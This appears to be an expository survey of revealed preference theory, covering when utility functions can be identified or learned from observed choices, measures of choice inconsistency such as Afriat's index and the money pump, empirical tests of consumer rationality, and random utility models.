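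Without quasilinear utility, prices give only directions. De Pascale and Pegon's *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (October 2026) examines what directions alone can determine about a quasi-convex function, which is the negative of a quasi-concave utility function. A collection of directions fits some quasi-convex function exactly when it contains no cycle in which every step goes strictly uphill. This holds for finite and infinite collections, and in many infinite-dimensional spaces of options. But the function need not be unique, even if the observer has every direction that could be added without creating such a cycle.

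We can restate their counterexample as a choice of room temperature. Let x be the number of degrees above someone's ideal. One utility function is −|x|. Another equals x below the ideal and −2x above it. Both fall as the temperature moves away from the ideal, so an observer who knows only whether warmer or cooler is better at each temperature can't tell them apart. But two degrees too cold is exactly as bad as two degrees too warm under the first function, and only half as bad under the second. No rescaling turns one function into the other, because different pairs of temperatures are equally good under each.

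The observer fails here because every path from the cold side to the warm side passes through the ideal temperature. With two goods and sufficiently smooth preferences, an observer could start at any bundle and trace its indifference curve by always moving at a right angle to the prices. So complete data on directions can reveal the indifference curves in favourable cases, but no general guarantee like Rockafellar's exists. De Pascale and Pegon's proof uses the axiom of choice because it has to select one ranking from many.

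When De Pascale and Pegon apply the result to purchases, they get a weaker version of GARP that forbids only cycles in which every step is strict. Suppose a shopper buys (3, 3) at prices (1, 1), when (2, 4) costs the same, and then buys (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), when (3, 3) is cheaper. GARP forbids this, but the weaker axiom allows it because the two bundles cost the same at the first purchase. The conclusion is also weaker, since the utility function they construct is guaranteed only to rank each chosen bundle above strictly cheaper ones. For this shopper, it must rank (2, 4) above (3, 3), even though the shopper first chose (3, 3) when both cost the same.

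### When the ambiguity is harmless

An observer rarely needs the whole function. Every function in the identified set ranks (3, 3) highest among the three observed bundles, so if the shopper can choose any of them, the predicted choice is the same however the other two are ranked. A grocer can also be sure that the shopper with 5 to spend will buy at least one loaf, since every permitted purchase contains between one and four. But that range is too wide to help the grocer decide whether to stock one loaf or four.

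If utility is quasilinear, the observer can measure utility differences in money. *Counterfactual and Welfare Analysis with an Approximate Model* (2020) uses linear programming to calculate the largest and smallest possible difference in utility between two bundles. If both have the same sign, every candidate utility function ranks the bundles the same way. In the apples-and-bread data, (3, 3) is worth between 1 and 3 more than (4, 1), so the shopper should be willing to pay 0.80 to exchange (4, 1) for (3, 3), but not 3.50, whichever candidate is correct. At a fee of 2, the shopper would accept the exchange under some candidates and refuse it under others.

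The candidate utility functions can all agree and still be wrong if the assumptions that define them are false. In the investor's case, every concave candidate predicted that the investor would choose the safe portfolio, but the investor preferred the other one. Halevy and colleagues note that non-convex preferences are common in choices that involve risk or other people's welfare, and they recommend checking for them with pairwise comparisons before relying on bounds that assume convexity.

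## When more choices bring the estimate closer to the true utility

An observer who follows the shopper for another hundred weeks will rule out some of the utility functions that fit the first three weeks of choices. The remaining functions may all converge on the true one, or some may stay as far from it as before, no matter how long the record gets. The outcome depends on which choices the observer sees and which preferences the observer allowed for at the start.

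### What it means to get closer

Estimated preferences converge to the true preference if, whenever the agent strictly prefers x to y, every estimate from some point on ranks all options close enough to x above all options close enough to y.

Estimates can converge and still get ties wrong. If the shopper's true utility is apples times loaves, four apples with one loaf, (4, 1), are exactly as good as one apple with four loaves, (1, 4). For q apples and r loaves, the estimates q^0.6·r^0.4, q^0.51·r^0.49, q^0.501·r^0.499 and so on all rank (4, 1) above (1, 4). They still converge, because every bundle that is truly better than (4, 1) is eventually ranked above it. The second estimate already ranks (1.1, 4) above (4, 1). In a graph, the estimated indifference curves move towards the true ones.

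Estimated utility functions converge to the true one if, within any bounded range of options, the largest gap between estimated and true values shrinks to zero. This is harder to guarantee than convergence of preferences, because many utility functions represent the same preference and the observer has to pick one every time the data grow.

### Purchases from budgets

The shopper whose utility is the square root of apples times loaves buys three of each when both cost 1. Five apples would need 1.8 loaves with them to be just as good, since 5 × 1.8 = 9. An observer who doesn't know the formula can approach this number through chains of purchases. The first purchase shows that three of each are at least as good as five apples with one loaf, which also cost 6. If the shopper later buys about 3.87 apples and 2.13 loaves, a bundle that was affordable at the first purchase, then five apples with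 1.51 loaves were affordable at the second. Longer chains, with the number of apples rising by the same percentage at each step, do better still:

| Purchases in the chain | Loaves with five apples that (3, 3) provably matches or beats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 1.74 |
| 16 | 1.77 |

After the first few purchases, doubling the length of the chain roughly halves the distance to 1.8. Chains that start from bundles with five apples approach 1.8 from above.

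Mas-Colell proved in 1978 that if the observed purchases eventually come arbitrarily close to every bundle, then any preferences that rationalise the growing data converge to the ones that generated it. This holds even if the observer picks a different rationalising preference each week, by any rule. *Identification of preferences, demand and equilibrium with finite data* (Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis, 2020) restates this result and adds that if the shopper strictly prefers one bundle to another, a finite number of purchases is enough to prove it. The observer can also predict purchases from new budgets to any desired accuracy once the data are rich enough.

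These results assume that the shopper's preference is continuous, that more is better and that a mixture of two bundles is always strictly better than the worse of them. The last condition excludes shoppers who dislike mixing foods, because an observer can't learn from their purchases how much they dislike the mixtures. A Lipschitz condition also limits how unevenly indifference curves can be spaced. If two neighbouring curves are a certain distance apart in one place, they can't be more than a fixed multiple of that distance apart in another. Kübler and colleagues find it surprising that the result needs this condition, because no finite number of purchases can test it.

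The theorem is about preferences, so it doesn't establish whether Afriat's envelopes converge as functions. *Some new approximation results for utilities in revealed preference theory* (Eberhard, Schreider and colleagues, 2009) gives conditions under which they do. The observer fixes the utility of one bundle and keeps every multiplier λᵢ at 1 or more. If the fitted gradients λᵢpᵢ also stay within bounds and stabilize as purchases accumulate, the envelopes converge to a concave utility function. When these conditions fail, the indifference curves may still converge even though the utility values assigned to them do not, so Eberhard and colleagues rescale the fitted functions to agree along one fixed line before comparing them.

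### Choices between pairs

The argument for convergence is short when each choice is between two bundles. Suppose the observer wants to know whether the shopper prefers (3, 3) to (4, 1) but never gets to ask about that exact pair. A choice between (2.9, 2.9) and (4.1, 1.1) can settle it. If the shopper takes the first, then (3, 3) must be better than (4, 1), because (3, 3) has more of both goods than the bundle the shopper took and (4, 1) has less of both than the one the shopper turned down. Kübler and colleagues prove that if the questions eventually come close to every possible pair, one of them will settle the comparison in this way for any two bundles that aren't tied. Within a bounded range, finitely many choices therefore settle all but an arbitrarily small share of the pairs, and the unsettled ones are close to ties.

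The argument assumes that the agent prefers more to less. Chambers and colleagues drop that assumption, so their theorem also covers options such as bills in Congress. In their study, Alice runs experiments in which Bob chooses between pairs of options. The options she uses must come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and she must eventually ask about every pair of them. If she does, and Bob's preference belongs to a closed set of locally strict preferences, then all preferences in that set that rationalise his choices converge to his own as she asks more questions.

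Local strictness rules out whole regions of tied options. To see why it is needed, suppose that Bob prefers more money to less and Alice asks him to choose between pairs of amounts from 0 to 10. He always takes the larger one. The utility function min(x, 5), which treats all amounts from 5 upwards as equally good, still rationalises every choice he makes. When he takes 8 over 7, the function implies a tie, and a tie is consistent with either choice. Alice therefore can't exclude this function, however many questions she asks. It is not locally strict, because all amounts close to 7 and 8 are tied too. Chambers and colleagues prove that two different locally strict preferences can't both be consistent with Bob's answers to all of Alice's questions.

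Even so, the estimates can go wrong if the set of candidates is not closed, meaning that preferences in the set can converge to one outside it. In an example from Chambers and colleagues, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, Bob prefers larger numbers, and Alice's questions never include 0. The function uₖ falls linearly from 1 at zero to 0 at 1/k, then rises linearly to 1 at the option 1. If the smallest number Alice has asked about is 0.1, then u₁₀ rationalises all Bob's answers, because it rises from 0.1 onwards. Once she has asked about 0.01, she can switch to u₁₀₀. Each of these functions is locally strict and ranks 0 level with the best option. The preferences converge to one in which 0 is as good as everything else, so Alice never learns that Bob likes it least. More extremely, for any true preference, there is a sequence of locally strict preferences that fits all the answers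 so far at every stage but converges to total indifference.

Assuming that Bob prefers more of every good removes both problems, provided transitivity is slightly weakened. Chambers and colleagues weaken it because the preferences that satisfy both this assumption and ordinary transitivity do not always form a closed set. Their version requires only that if x is at least as good as y, y is strictly better than z, and z is at least as good as w, then x is at least as good as w. Alice's estimate from a finite number of choices may therefore violate ordinary transitivity, but if Bob's own preference is transitive, the violations disappear in the limit.

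### When the agent makes mistakes

A single mistake by Bob can leave Alice with no preference that fits all his choices. Chambers and colleagues propose that she choose the candidate that contradicts the fewest of his observed choices. They prove that this estimate converges in probability to his true preference if she draws her pairs at random from the whole range of options, exact ties almost never come up, and Bob is always more likely to choose the better option than the worse one. The set of candidates must be closed and locally strict, as before. Alice doesn't need to know how often Bob makes mistakes or which pairs he is more likely to get wrong.

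More choices help even when the agent makes mistakes, because the choices contradict a false preference more often than the true one. Suppose Bob chooses the worse option 30% of the time, and a rival preference disagrees with his own on one pair in ten. In 1,000 questions, his own preference contradicts about 300 of his choices. The rival contradicts about 270 of the 900 choices on which the two preferences agree and about 70 of the other 100, for a total of about 340. The gap of about 40 grows in proportion to the number of questions, while random variation grows only with its square root.

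### The right preference and a vanishing utility

Even if Alice has the preference exactly right, her estimates of the utility function can converge to something useless. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, show this with an expected-utility maximiser. The zero point and unit of the agent's utility function v are arbitrary, so they take

vₖ = βₖ + v/k

and choose the constant βₖ so that the squares of the values of vₖ add up to 1. This looks like a sensible way to standardise the scale. For three prizes with true utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, it gives:

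| k | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.908 | 0.408 | −0.092 |
| 10 | 0.626 | 0.576 | 0.526 |
| 100 | 0.582 | 0.577 | 0.572 |
| limit | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

In every numbered row, B is exactly halfway between A and C, so each vₖ ranks every gamble correctly. But the estimates converge to the utility function in the last row, where all gambles are tied, as they would be for an agent who is indifferent between all outcomes.

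This example shows that uniqueness up to a zero point and unit is not enough to recover a model's utility function from choices, though economists often argue that it is. Each vₖ is unique in this sense for the preference it represents, but Alice can still choose a new zero and a new unit each time, and here she shrinks the unit until the differences vanish. Requiring the squares to add up to 1 restricts the zero and the unit jointly without fixing either.

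*Recovering Utility* fixes the problem by working with money. Let the amounts run from a to b, assume that the agent never prefers a gamble that is worse at every level of payoff, and set u(a) = 0 and u(b) = 1. If the estimated preferences converge to the true one, the utilities must now converge too, because u(x) is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between x for certain and a lottery that pays b with probability p and a otherwise. For example, if a = 0 and b = 100, an agent who is indifferent between 30 for certain and a 55% chance of 100 has u(30) = 0.55. A higher p makes the lottery strictly better, so only one value of p can produce indifference, and estimates that get the preference nearly right must get p nearly right.

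Using money as the prize matters because Alice then knows in advance that b is better than a. With unfamiliar prizes, she might choose two endpoints that the agent values equally, and no utility function for the agent could give them the values 0 and 1. The result also covers gambles on events without stated probabilities. If the agent maximises expected utility under its own beliefs, Alice recovers both the beliefs and the utilities.

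A 1977 theorem by Mas-Colell guarantees that some rule for turning preferences into utility functions makes the utility functions converge whenever the preferences do. But he doubted there was a simple way to construct such a rule, and the functions it produces need not have the expected-utility form that an economist wants to estimate.

### How slowly the guarantee improves

For noisy choices between bundles, Chambers and colleagues also bound the error in the utility function itself. They measure the utility of a bundle by the equal-quantities bundle that is just as good. For the shopper with the square-root formula, four apples and one loaf are as good as two of each, so the utility of (4, 1) is 2. The estimate uₙ is the candidate that agrees with the most observed choices. With probability at least 1 − δ, its distance from the true function u* satisfies

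ρ(uₙ, u*) ≤ C(K√(V/n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n))^(1/D)

The symbols have these meanings:

- ρ is the distance between two utility functions, for example the largest gap between their values.
- n is the number of observed choices.
- δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails.
- V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the set of candidates is. It is the largest number of questions for which some candidate fits every possible pattern of answers.
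- C and K are constants that depend on the setting but not on n or on the agent's preference.
- D depends on d, the number of goods. It is d if there is a common limit on how steep the utility functions can be (the Lipschitz case), and 2d if preferences are homothetic, meaning that multiplying two bundles by the same number never changes which is better.

Both terms in the bracket shrink as 1/√n, so the bound shrinks as n^(−1/(2D)). Halving the bound therefore takes 2^(2D) times as many choices. With five goods, that is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many choices in the Lipschitz case and 2²⁰, or about a million times as many, in the homothetic case.

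The Lipschitz figure may be too optimistic. The theorem states D = d, but the paper's proof gives an exponent of 2d for Lipschitz utilities as well, so the proof as written supports only the million-fold figure.

Either way, the bound has to hold for the least favourable preference in the set, so the actual error may fall much faster. The bound also gives no information when V is infinite, because the right-hand side is then infinite for every n. This happens if the observer assumes only that more is better. Any number of bundles can cost 6 when both prices are 1, and none of them has more of both goods than another. A preference for more can therefore rank them in any order, so whatever the answers to questions about separate pairs, some such preference fits them. The estimate still converges in the settings the theorem covers, but the observer can't say how much data will be enough.

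The bound also assumes that Bob's chance of choosing the better option stays above some fixed number greater than one half, even when two options are almost equally good. Under the logit model, a common description of noisy choice, that chance falls towards one half as the utilities approach each other. Chambers and colleagues give a separate bound for expected utility that allows for this. With three prizes, halving the error in the standardised utilities takes up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times the data if the chance stays above the fixed number, and up to 2²⁰ times if its excess over one half shrinks in proportion to the difference in utility.

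### Predicting the next purchase

Computer scientists try to predict most of a shopper's later purchases from a number of observed ones, which is a more modest goal than recovering the whole function. They assume that the prices and budgets for both sets of purchases come from the same unknown distribution. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, stress that this is harder than rationalising the data. An Afriat envelope has one plane for each observed purchase, so it can fit those purchases without predicting later ones well.

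In this setting, Beigman and Vohra showed that no finite number of purchases is enough if the observer assumes only that utility is increasing and concave. Suppose 1,000 budget lines touch the curve apples × loaves = 9, each at a different point, and two bundles are marked on each line, one just to either side of that point. If the marks are close enough to the curve, none of them is affordable on any other line. The shopper could therefore choose either mark on each line without violating GARP, and by Afriat's theorem some concave utility function fits each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of choices. An observer who sees the shopper's choices on 100 of the lines learns nothing about which marks the shopper would choose on the other 900.

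This is consistent with Mas-Colell's theorem, in which the error for any one shopper eventually disappears as the data grow. Beigman and Vohra ask for a number of purchases, set in advance, that is enough for every shopper and every distribution. But whatever number the observer chooses, some shopper needs more. Beigman and Vohra also proved that finite data can be enough if the possible utility functions satisfy a condition that bounds jumps. Later work has looked for classes of utility functions simple enough to need little data.

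The simplest class is linear utility, in which each unit of a good adds a fixed value. If only a limited amount of each good is for sale, a shopper with linear utility buys goods in order of value per unit of money until the budget runs out. If the shopper buys a larger share of the available apples than of the available bread when an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, an apple must be worth at least half a loaf. If the shopper buys bread first when an apple costs 3 and a loaf costs 4, an apple is worth at most three quarters of a loaf. Zadimoghaddam and Roth's algorithm keeps such a lower and upper limit for every pair of goods. It can go wrong only when a new price ratio falls between the two limits, which becomes rare as the limits get closer together.

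For d goods and an error rate of ε, their algorithm needs on the order of d²/ε purchases, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) reduced this to d/ε and proved that no method can do substantially better. The 2014 method looks for the list of values under which the purchased bundles beat all the alternatives by the widest margin. With ten goods, an error rate of 5% and an accepted risk of 5%, the number of purchases falls from about 15,200 to about 660. These figures include the logarithmic factors but leave out constant factors.

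The agent's utility may not be linear. Balcan and colleagues show that if the best linear function mispredicts a share η of purchases, the observer can still find one that mispredicts at most η + ε, although this may take more data, and more purchases won't reduce η itself. Zadimoghaddam and Roth also treat utilities in which each good adds its own concave value, by splitting the range of each good into k steps and comparing the slopes at all the steps. The number of purchases needed then grows roughly as (dk)², so dividing each range into ten steps requires about a hundred times as much data as the linear case. Dawkins and colleagues' bounds for fitting gradients also depend on restricting the class of functions.

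### When the observer picks the questions

So far, the observer has taken whatever prices came along, but a seller can set prices to learn the utility faster. Suppose a shopper has linear utility and an apple is worth some unknown fraction of a loaf. At each purchase, the observer learns only whether that fraction is above or below the ratio of the apple's price to the loaf's. If the ratios are random numbers between 0 and 1, then after 20 purchases the unknown fraction typically lies in a gap about 0.095 wide. A seller who always sets the ratio in the middle of the remaining gap halves the gap each time, so after 20 purchases it is less than a millionth wide.

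Balcan and colleagues compare the two situations for four classes of utility function. In the table, b is the number of bits needed to write each parameter, and κ is the number of straight pieces in each good's value. The table omits logarithmic factors.

| Utility function | Random prices | Chosen prices |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | d/ε | b·d |
| Separate concave value for each good, in straight pieces | κd/ε, if the lengths of the pieces are known | b·κ·d |
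| Constant elasticity of substitution | d/ε, if the elasticity is known | a fixed number |
| Fixed proportions | a fixed number | a fixed number |

The columns measure different kinds of learning. With random prices, the observer learns to predict all but a share ε of purchases, while with chosen prices the observer learns the utility function exactly, apart from its arbitrary scale.

The last two rows need so few questions because a single purchase can reveal an equation instead of an inequality. Someone who uses two wheels with every bicycle frame buys them in that proportion whatever they cost, so one purchase is enough. Utility with constant elasticity of substitution has the form (a₁q^s + a₂r^s)^(1/s) for two goods, where s measures how easily one replaces the other. As long as the shopper buys some of both and doesn't exhaust the supply of either, the quantities satisfy

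a₁/a₂ = (p₁/p₂)(q/r)^(1−s)

The shopper with the square-root formula buys equal quantities at equal prices, so a₁ = a₂. At prices 1 and 2, the same shopper buys six apples and three loaves, so 1 = ½ × 2^(1−s) and s = 0. This is the limiting case in which utility is the square root of the product of the two quantities. The two purchases identify the utility function completely, but only because the observer assumed a formula whose only unknowns were a₁, a₂ and s.

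An observer who cannot control prices can still learn more from each question. Zadimoghaddam and Roth consider a shopper who is shown a proposed basket and, if it is poor, names the pairs of goods that the proposal ranked wrongly by a clear margin. The amount of data needed then grows roughly in proportion to the number of goods instead of its square, although it rises faster as the observer demands a lower error rate.

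A guarantee based on random prices covers only later purchases at prices from the same distribution, so it no longer holds if a tax or a shortage changes that distribution. A seller who has identified the function exactly can predict purchases at any prices, but has to assume that the shopper answers honestly. Chambers and colleagues point out that agents may manipulate what an observer learns, though they do not account for this in their own results. A shopper who realises that this week's purchases will set next week's prices has a reason not to buy a favourite food.

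## Choices that no utility function fits exactly

A shopper with 7 to spend buys three apples and one loaf on a day when apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1. Later the prices swap, and the shopper spends 7 on one apple and three loaves. Each bundle would have cost 5 on the day the shopper bought the other, so each is strictly revealed preferred to the other. No locally non-satiated utility function rationalises both purchases.

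The shopper may have misread a price, cooked for guests on one of the days, or not paid attention. Most long records of real choices contain conflicts like this, and a test that returns only pass or fail treats a shopper who made one mistake the same as one who buys at random.

### Measuring the violation

Afriat's efficiency index measures how far the budgets must shrink for the conflict to disappear. For a given number e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as evidence that the shopper preferred it to another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which the purchases satisfy GARP. Here the budget has to fall from 7 to 5, so the index is 5/7, or about 0.71. A shopper who satisfies GARP scores 1.

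At 5/7, some utility function fits in a weaker sense. It ranks no bundle costing up to 5/7 of what the shopper spent above the one they bought. One such function is the smaller of 2q + r and q + 2r, for q apples and r loaves. It gives both purchased bundles a utility of 5, and no bundle costing 5 or less had a higher utility. Dziewulski and colleagues mention another interpretation, in which shoppers can't tell similar bundles apart and the index reflects how big a difference must be before they notice it.

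Many empirical papers describe a score of 0.8 as wasting 20% of income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste presupposes some measure of welfare, and no utility function fits the choices to provide one. In the apples and bread example, at least one of the two purchases cost 2 more than it had to under any utility function. If (1, 3) is at least as good as (3, 1), the shopper could have saved 2 by buying it for 5 on the first day. If not, the shopper could have saved 2 by buying (3, 1) on the second day. The other purchase may have wasted nothing.

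Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985 finding the largest subset of the purchases that satisfies GARP. This is similar to using the estimator that contradicts the fewest choices. For this shopper, the largest such subset contains one of the two purchases.

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, by Echenique, Lee and Shum, introduces the money pump index. A trader who knew the shopper's habits could buy each bundle for 5 on the day the shopper didn't want it and sell it to the shopper for 7 on the other day. The trader's profit would be 4, or 29% of the shopper's total spending of 14. Dean and Martin's minimum cost index instead measures the lowest cost of removing enough revealed preferences to break every cycle. Removing either of the two here costs 2, or 14% of spending.

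These measures can rank people differently. Echenique gives an example of a shopper who spends 1 on each of two occasions. The other bundle would have cost 0.5 the first time and 0.8 the second.

| Measure | Apples and bread | Echenique's shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat's efficiency index | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Largest consistent subset | 50% | 50% |
| Money pump index | 29% | 35% |
| Minimum cost index | 14% | 10% |

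Echenique's shopper is the more consistent of the two by Afriat's index but the less consistent by the money pump. Afriat's index depends only on the step in a cycle where the shopper could have saved the smallest share of the budget. Here, cutting the budgets to just below 0.8 of their actual size breaks the cycle, so the index doesn't reflect the other step, where the alternative bundle was available at half price. Echenique and colleagues give an extreme example, a cycle of three purchases in which two of the steps are exact ties. The slightest reduction in the budgets breaks this cycle, so Afriat's index is 1, although the trader's profit can come arbitrarily close to everything the shopper spends.

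Afriat's index can also fail to reflect how often someone is inconsistent. In Echenique's example, Alice and Bob have the same two conflicting tastes. Alice follows one of them in nine periods out of ten and Bob switches every period, yet both score 0.8. The size of the largest consistent subset does differ, at nine purchases for Alice and five for Bob, but this measure doesn't account for the size of a conflict, so a slip that costs a penny counts as much as one that costs half the budget.

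The money pump index is hard to summarize for a whole record of choices because it gives a number for each cycle, and a record of 26 purchases has about 4 × 10²⁵ potential cycles. In a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues show that even the mean or median over a person's violations is computationally hard to find. The mean also doesn't rise with the number of violations.

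### What people score

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 1,182 adults from a representative Dutch panel 25 decisions each. Subjects divided a budget between two accounts, with a different exchange rate between the accounts in each decision. The computer then picked one decision and one of its two accounts at random and paid €0.25 for each point in that account. Silverman (2015), one of the experimenters, reports in slides a mean efficiency index of 0.881 and a median of 0.930, with a tenth of the subjects at or below 0.676. A score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19% more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes, education and occupations. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the experiment measures a general ability to make decisions.

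If it does, people who score well in an experiment should also score well in a shop. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked this with 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. The customers made 22 decisions similar to the Dutch ones, and the chain supplied 24 months of their meat and vegetable purchases. The average index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but customers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated, both on this index and on the other three measures.

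This is weaker evidence against a single general ability than it seems, because the supermarket scores are barely stable. The same customers' scores had a correlation of only 0.11 to 0.19 between one pair of years and another, and a score that noisy can't correlate strongly with anything. Correlations were higher between experimental tasks. Among 302 other customers, consistency in gambling decisions had a correlation of 0.41 with consistency in dividing money with a stranger and 0.31 with consistency in choosing between ham and tomatoes.

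### Would random choices pass?

A high score means little if someone choosing at random would also get one. Suppose a shopper faces the two budgets from the start of this section and picks a random point on each budget line. The two picks conflict only if the shopper spends more than two thirds of the money on apples when apples are expensive and more than two thirds on bread when bread is expensive. Each has a probability of 1/3, so both happen with probability 1/9, and the random shopper passes 89% of the time.

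A test's power is its ability to detect choices like these. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the random benchmark to Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers choosing randomly on their budget lines. It also describes the Afriat Power Index, which measures how much the budgets would have to change before data that pass the test would fail it. The shopper who bought (4, 1), (1, 4) and (3, 3) in three weeks passed GARP, but the budgets would have to grow by half before any conflict appeared, so the pass is weak evidence that the shopper was maximising anything.

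Longer experiments are better at telling utility maximisers from random choosers. With the 22 budgets in the experiment on supermarket customers, only 1.5% of simulated random choosers scored above 0.9. Chen and colleagues also used a tougher benchmark that keeps each person's spending habits. They took the shares a person had spent on each good, shuffled them among that person's budgets 10,000 times, and counted the person as an approximate utility maximiser if fewer than 5% of the shuffles scored higher than the real choices. In the experiment 77% of the customers passed, but in the supermarket only 23% did. So although supermarket scores averaged 0.946, most customers' scores were not clearly better than they would have got by ignoring price changes and varying their spending haphazardly.

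### Many goods and few observations

The GARP test becomes easier to pass as goods are added, if the number of observations stays fixed and relative prices vary enough. Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, under these conditions, the share of all possible choices that satisfy GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows.

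Extending the two-budget example shows why. Suppose half the goods cost 2 and the other half cost 1, and then the prices swap. A violation still requires the shopper to spend over two thirds of the money on the more expensive half both times. With two goods, that half is a single good, so only one spending share has to be that large each time. With twenty goods, the shares of ten goods have to add up to over two thirds, and if the shares are random, their total tends to be near one half.

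| Number of goods | Random shoppers who pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | 88.9% |
| 4 | 93.3% |
| 10 | 97.9% |
| 20 | 99.6% |

Longer cycles are no easier to produce by accident. In every cycle, there is at least one step at which prices relative to income, taken as a simple average across goods, are higher than when the shopper bought the next bundle in the cycle. For that bundle to be affordable at the higher average, the shopper must have concentrated on goods whose prices relative to income were not higher.

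Crawford and Tian ran simulations with price variation taken from the grocery purchases of 2,100 households in Denver. With ten observations, more than 90% of random choices passed once there were nine goods. With fifty observations, it took more goods to reach such a high pass rate, but 95% still passed with 20 goods. If the experimental design of Choi and colleagues were extended from two goods to 20, 60% of random choices would pass.

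The GARP test regains power if the observer assumes that goods fall into groups and that the shopper's ranking within each group doesn't depend on the rest of the basket. With 24 goods and ten observations, 99.96% of random choices pass GARP. Splitting the goods into six groups of four reduces this to at most 7%. But a shopper who fails the grouped test may still be consistent, because their ranking within a group may depend on what else is in the basket. The supermarket study made a similar assumption when it reduced each month's shopping to a quantity of meat and a quantity of vegetables.

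### Errors in the record

Errors in the data can make a shopper's consistent choices look inconsistent. Supermarket data, for example, often contain the shelf price but not the discount the shopper got at the till. Echenique and colleagues use the money pump to test whether such errors could account for a violation.

For two purchases, the trader's profit is (p₁ − p₂)·(x₁ − x₂), which is 4 for the apples and bread. The test assumes that the shopper is rational at the true prices and that an extra unit of money is worth the same on both occasions, as it is for a quasilinear shopper. Under these assumptions, the product can't be positive at the true prices, so errors in the recorded prices must account for all of the apparent profit. If each recorded price has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ, the errors' contribution has a standard deviation of σ√2 times the distance between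 the bundles, or 4σ here. At the usual 5% level, a profit of 4 is too large to attribute to errors if σ is below about 0.61. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.61 would be very large for true prices around 1 and 2.

In two years of food purchases by 494 American households, 396 households violated GARP, but the profit from a typical money pump was only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month. A test comparing this profit with an upper bound on what errors could produce did not reject rationality. This is weak support for rationality, because using an upper bound makes the test reject too seldom.

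Measurement error can't explain every violation of GARP. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) gives an example at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1) in which the observed purchases vary at random. No errors that average zero and keep the shopper on the same budget line can make these purchases consistent with GARP.

### Choice frequencies and utility differences

Instead of scoring inconsistency, an observer can build it into the model. In a random utility model, the agent's utility for option j on a given occasion is vⱼ + εⱼ, where vⱼ is fixed and εⱼ is random, and the agent takes the option with the highest total. If the random terms are independent and follow what statisticians call a type-I extreme-value distribution, the probability of choosing j has a simple form, known as the logit formula:

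P(j) = exp(vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(vₖ)

where the sum runs over all the options on the menu.

Suppose an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. With two options, the formula gives v_A − v_B = ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, and v_B − v_C = ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. So the gap between B and C is about twice the gap between A and B, and the agent should choose A over C about 95% of the time. A single choice from each pair would have shown only the order. Frequencies also show the relative sizes of the gaps, because noise reverses small differences more often than large ones. If the agent had chosen A over B every time, the formula would have given an infinite gap, and the observer would again know only the order.

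Utilities are measured in units of the noise's spread. Doubling every v and every ε leaves all the choice frequencies unchanged, so an agent with strong tastes and large errors looks the same as one with mild tastes and small errors.

The shape of the noise also matters, and the observer has to assume it. Here are the same frequencies under three distributions for the random term, with the gap between A and B as the unit:

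| Noise | Gap between B and C | Predicted choice of A over C | Gap for a pair that splits 99.9% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value (logit) | 2.0 | 95.2% | 6.9 |
| Normal | 1.9 | 96.3% | 5.0 |
| Uniform | 1.9 | 97.5% | 3.6 |

The three distributions give fairly similar utility gaps for pairs on which the agent often wavers. For the lopsided pair, the logit gap is nearly double the uniform one. Observing more choices from that pair would not show which distribution is right, because each can match any frequency strictly between 0 and 100%.

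Logit also restricts how new options affect old ones. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (Scheid, Wan and colleagues, 2026) retells a standard example in which a traveller takes the car half the time and a blue bus half the time, and then an otherwise identical red bus starts running. The red bus should mostly replace trips on the blue bus, but logit gives each option a third. A mixed logit model avoids this by averaging over several types of traveller, some of whom strongly prefer cars and others buses. McFadden and Train showed in 2000 that, under regularity conditions, such mixtures can approximate any random utility model as closely as we like. This flexibility also means that many different mixtures fit the same choice frequencies.

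### Reporting a range

The observer can accept this and report every prediction that fits the observed choices. If we know only that the car and the blue bus each get half the trips, and that travellers take whatever they like best at the time, the car's share after the red bus arrives could be anything from 0 to 50%. An extra option can't make the car more popular, but everyone might prefer the red bus to the car.

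Scheid and colleagues compute such ranges for mixed logit without restricting the distribution of types. They find the highest and lowest predicted frequency by linear programming, and prove that every value in between is possible. With r restrictions from the observed frequencies, r + 2 types of agent are enough to produce any value in the range. Analysts often approximate tastes with a fixed grid of types, which can make the range look narrower than it is. Under further conditions, the estimated ends of the range have normally distributed errors in large samples, so the observer can compute confidence intervals for them.

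Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, returns to GARP. Any set of choices fits a random utility model if the random terms can be large enough, so he looks for the utilities that need the smallest random terms, measured in dollars. These terms are the smallest adjustments that would make the choices consistent, much like the budget reductions in Afriat's index. He also points out that a random term could be either a mistake or a passing taste, since the two can't be told apart from choices.

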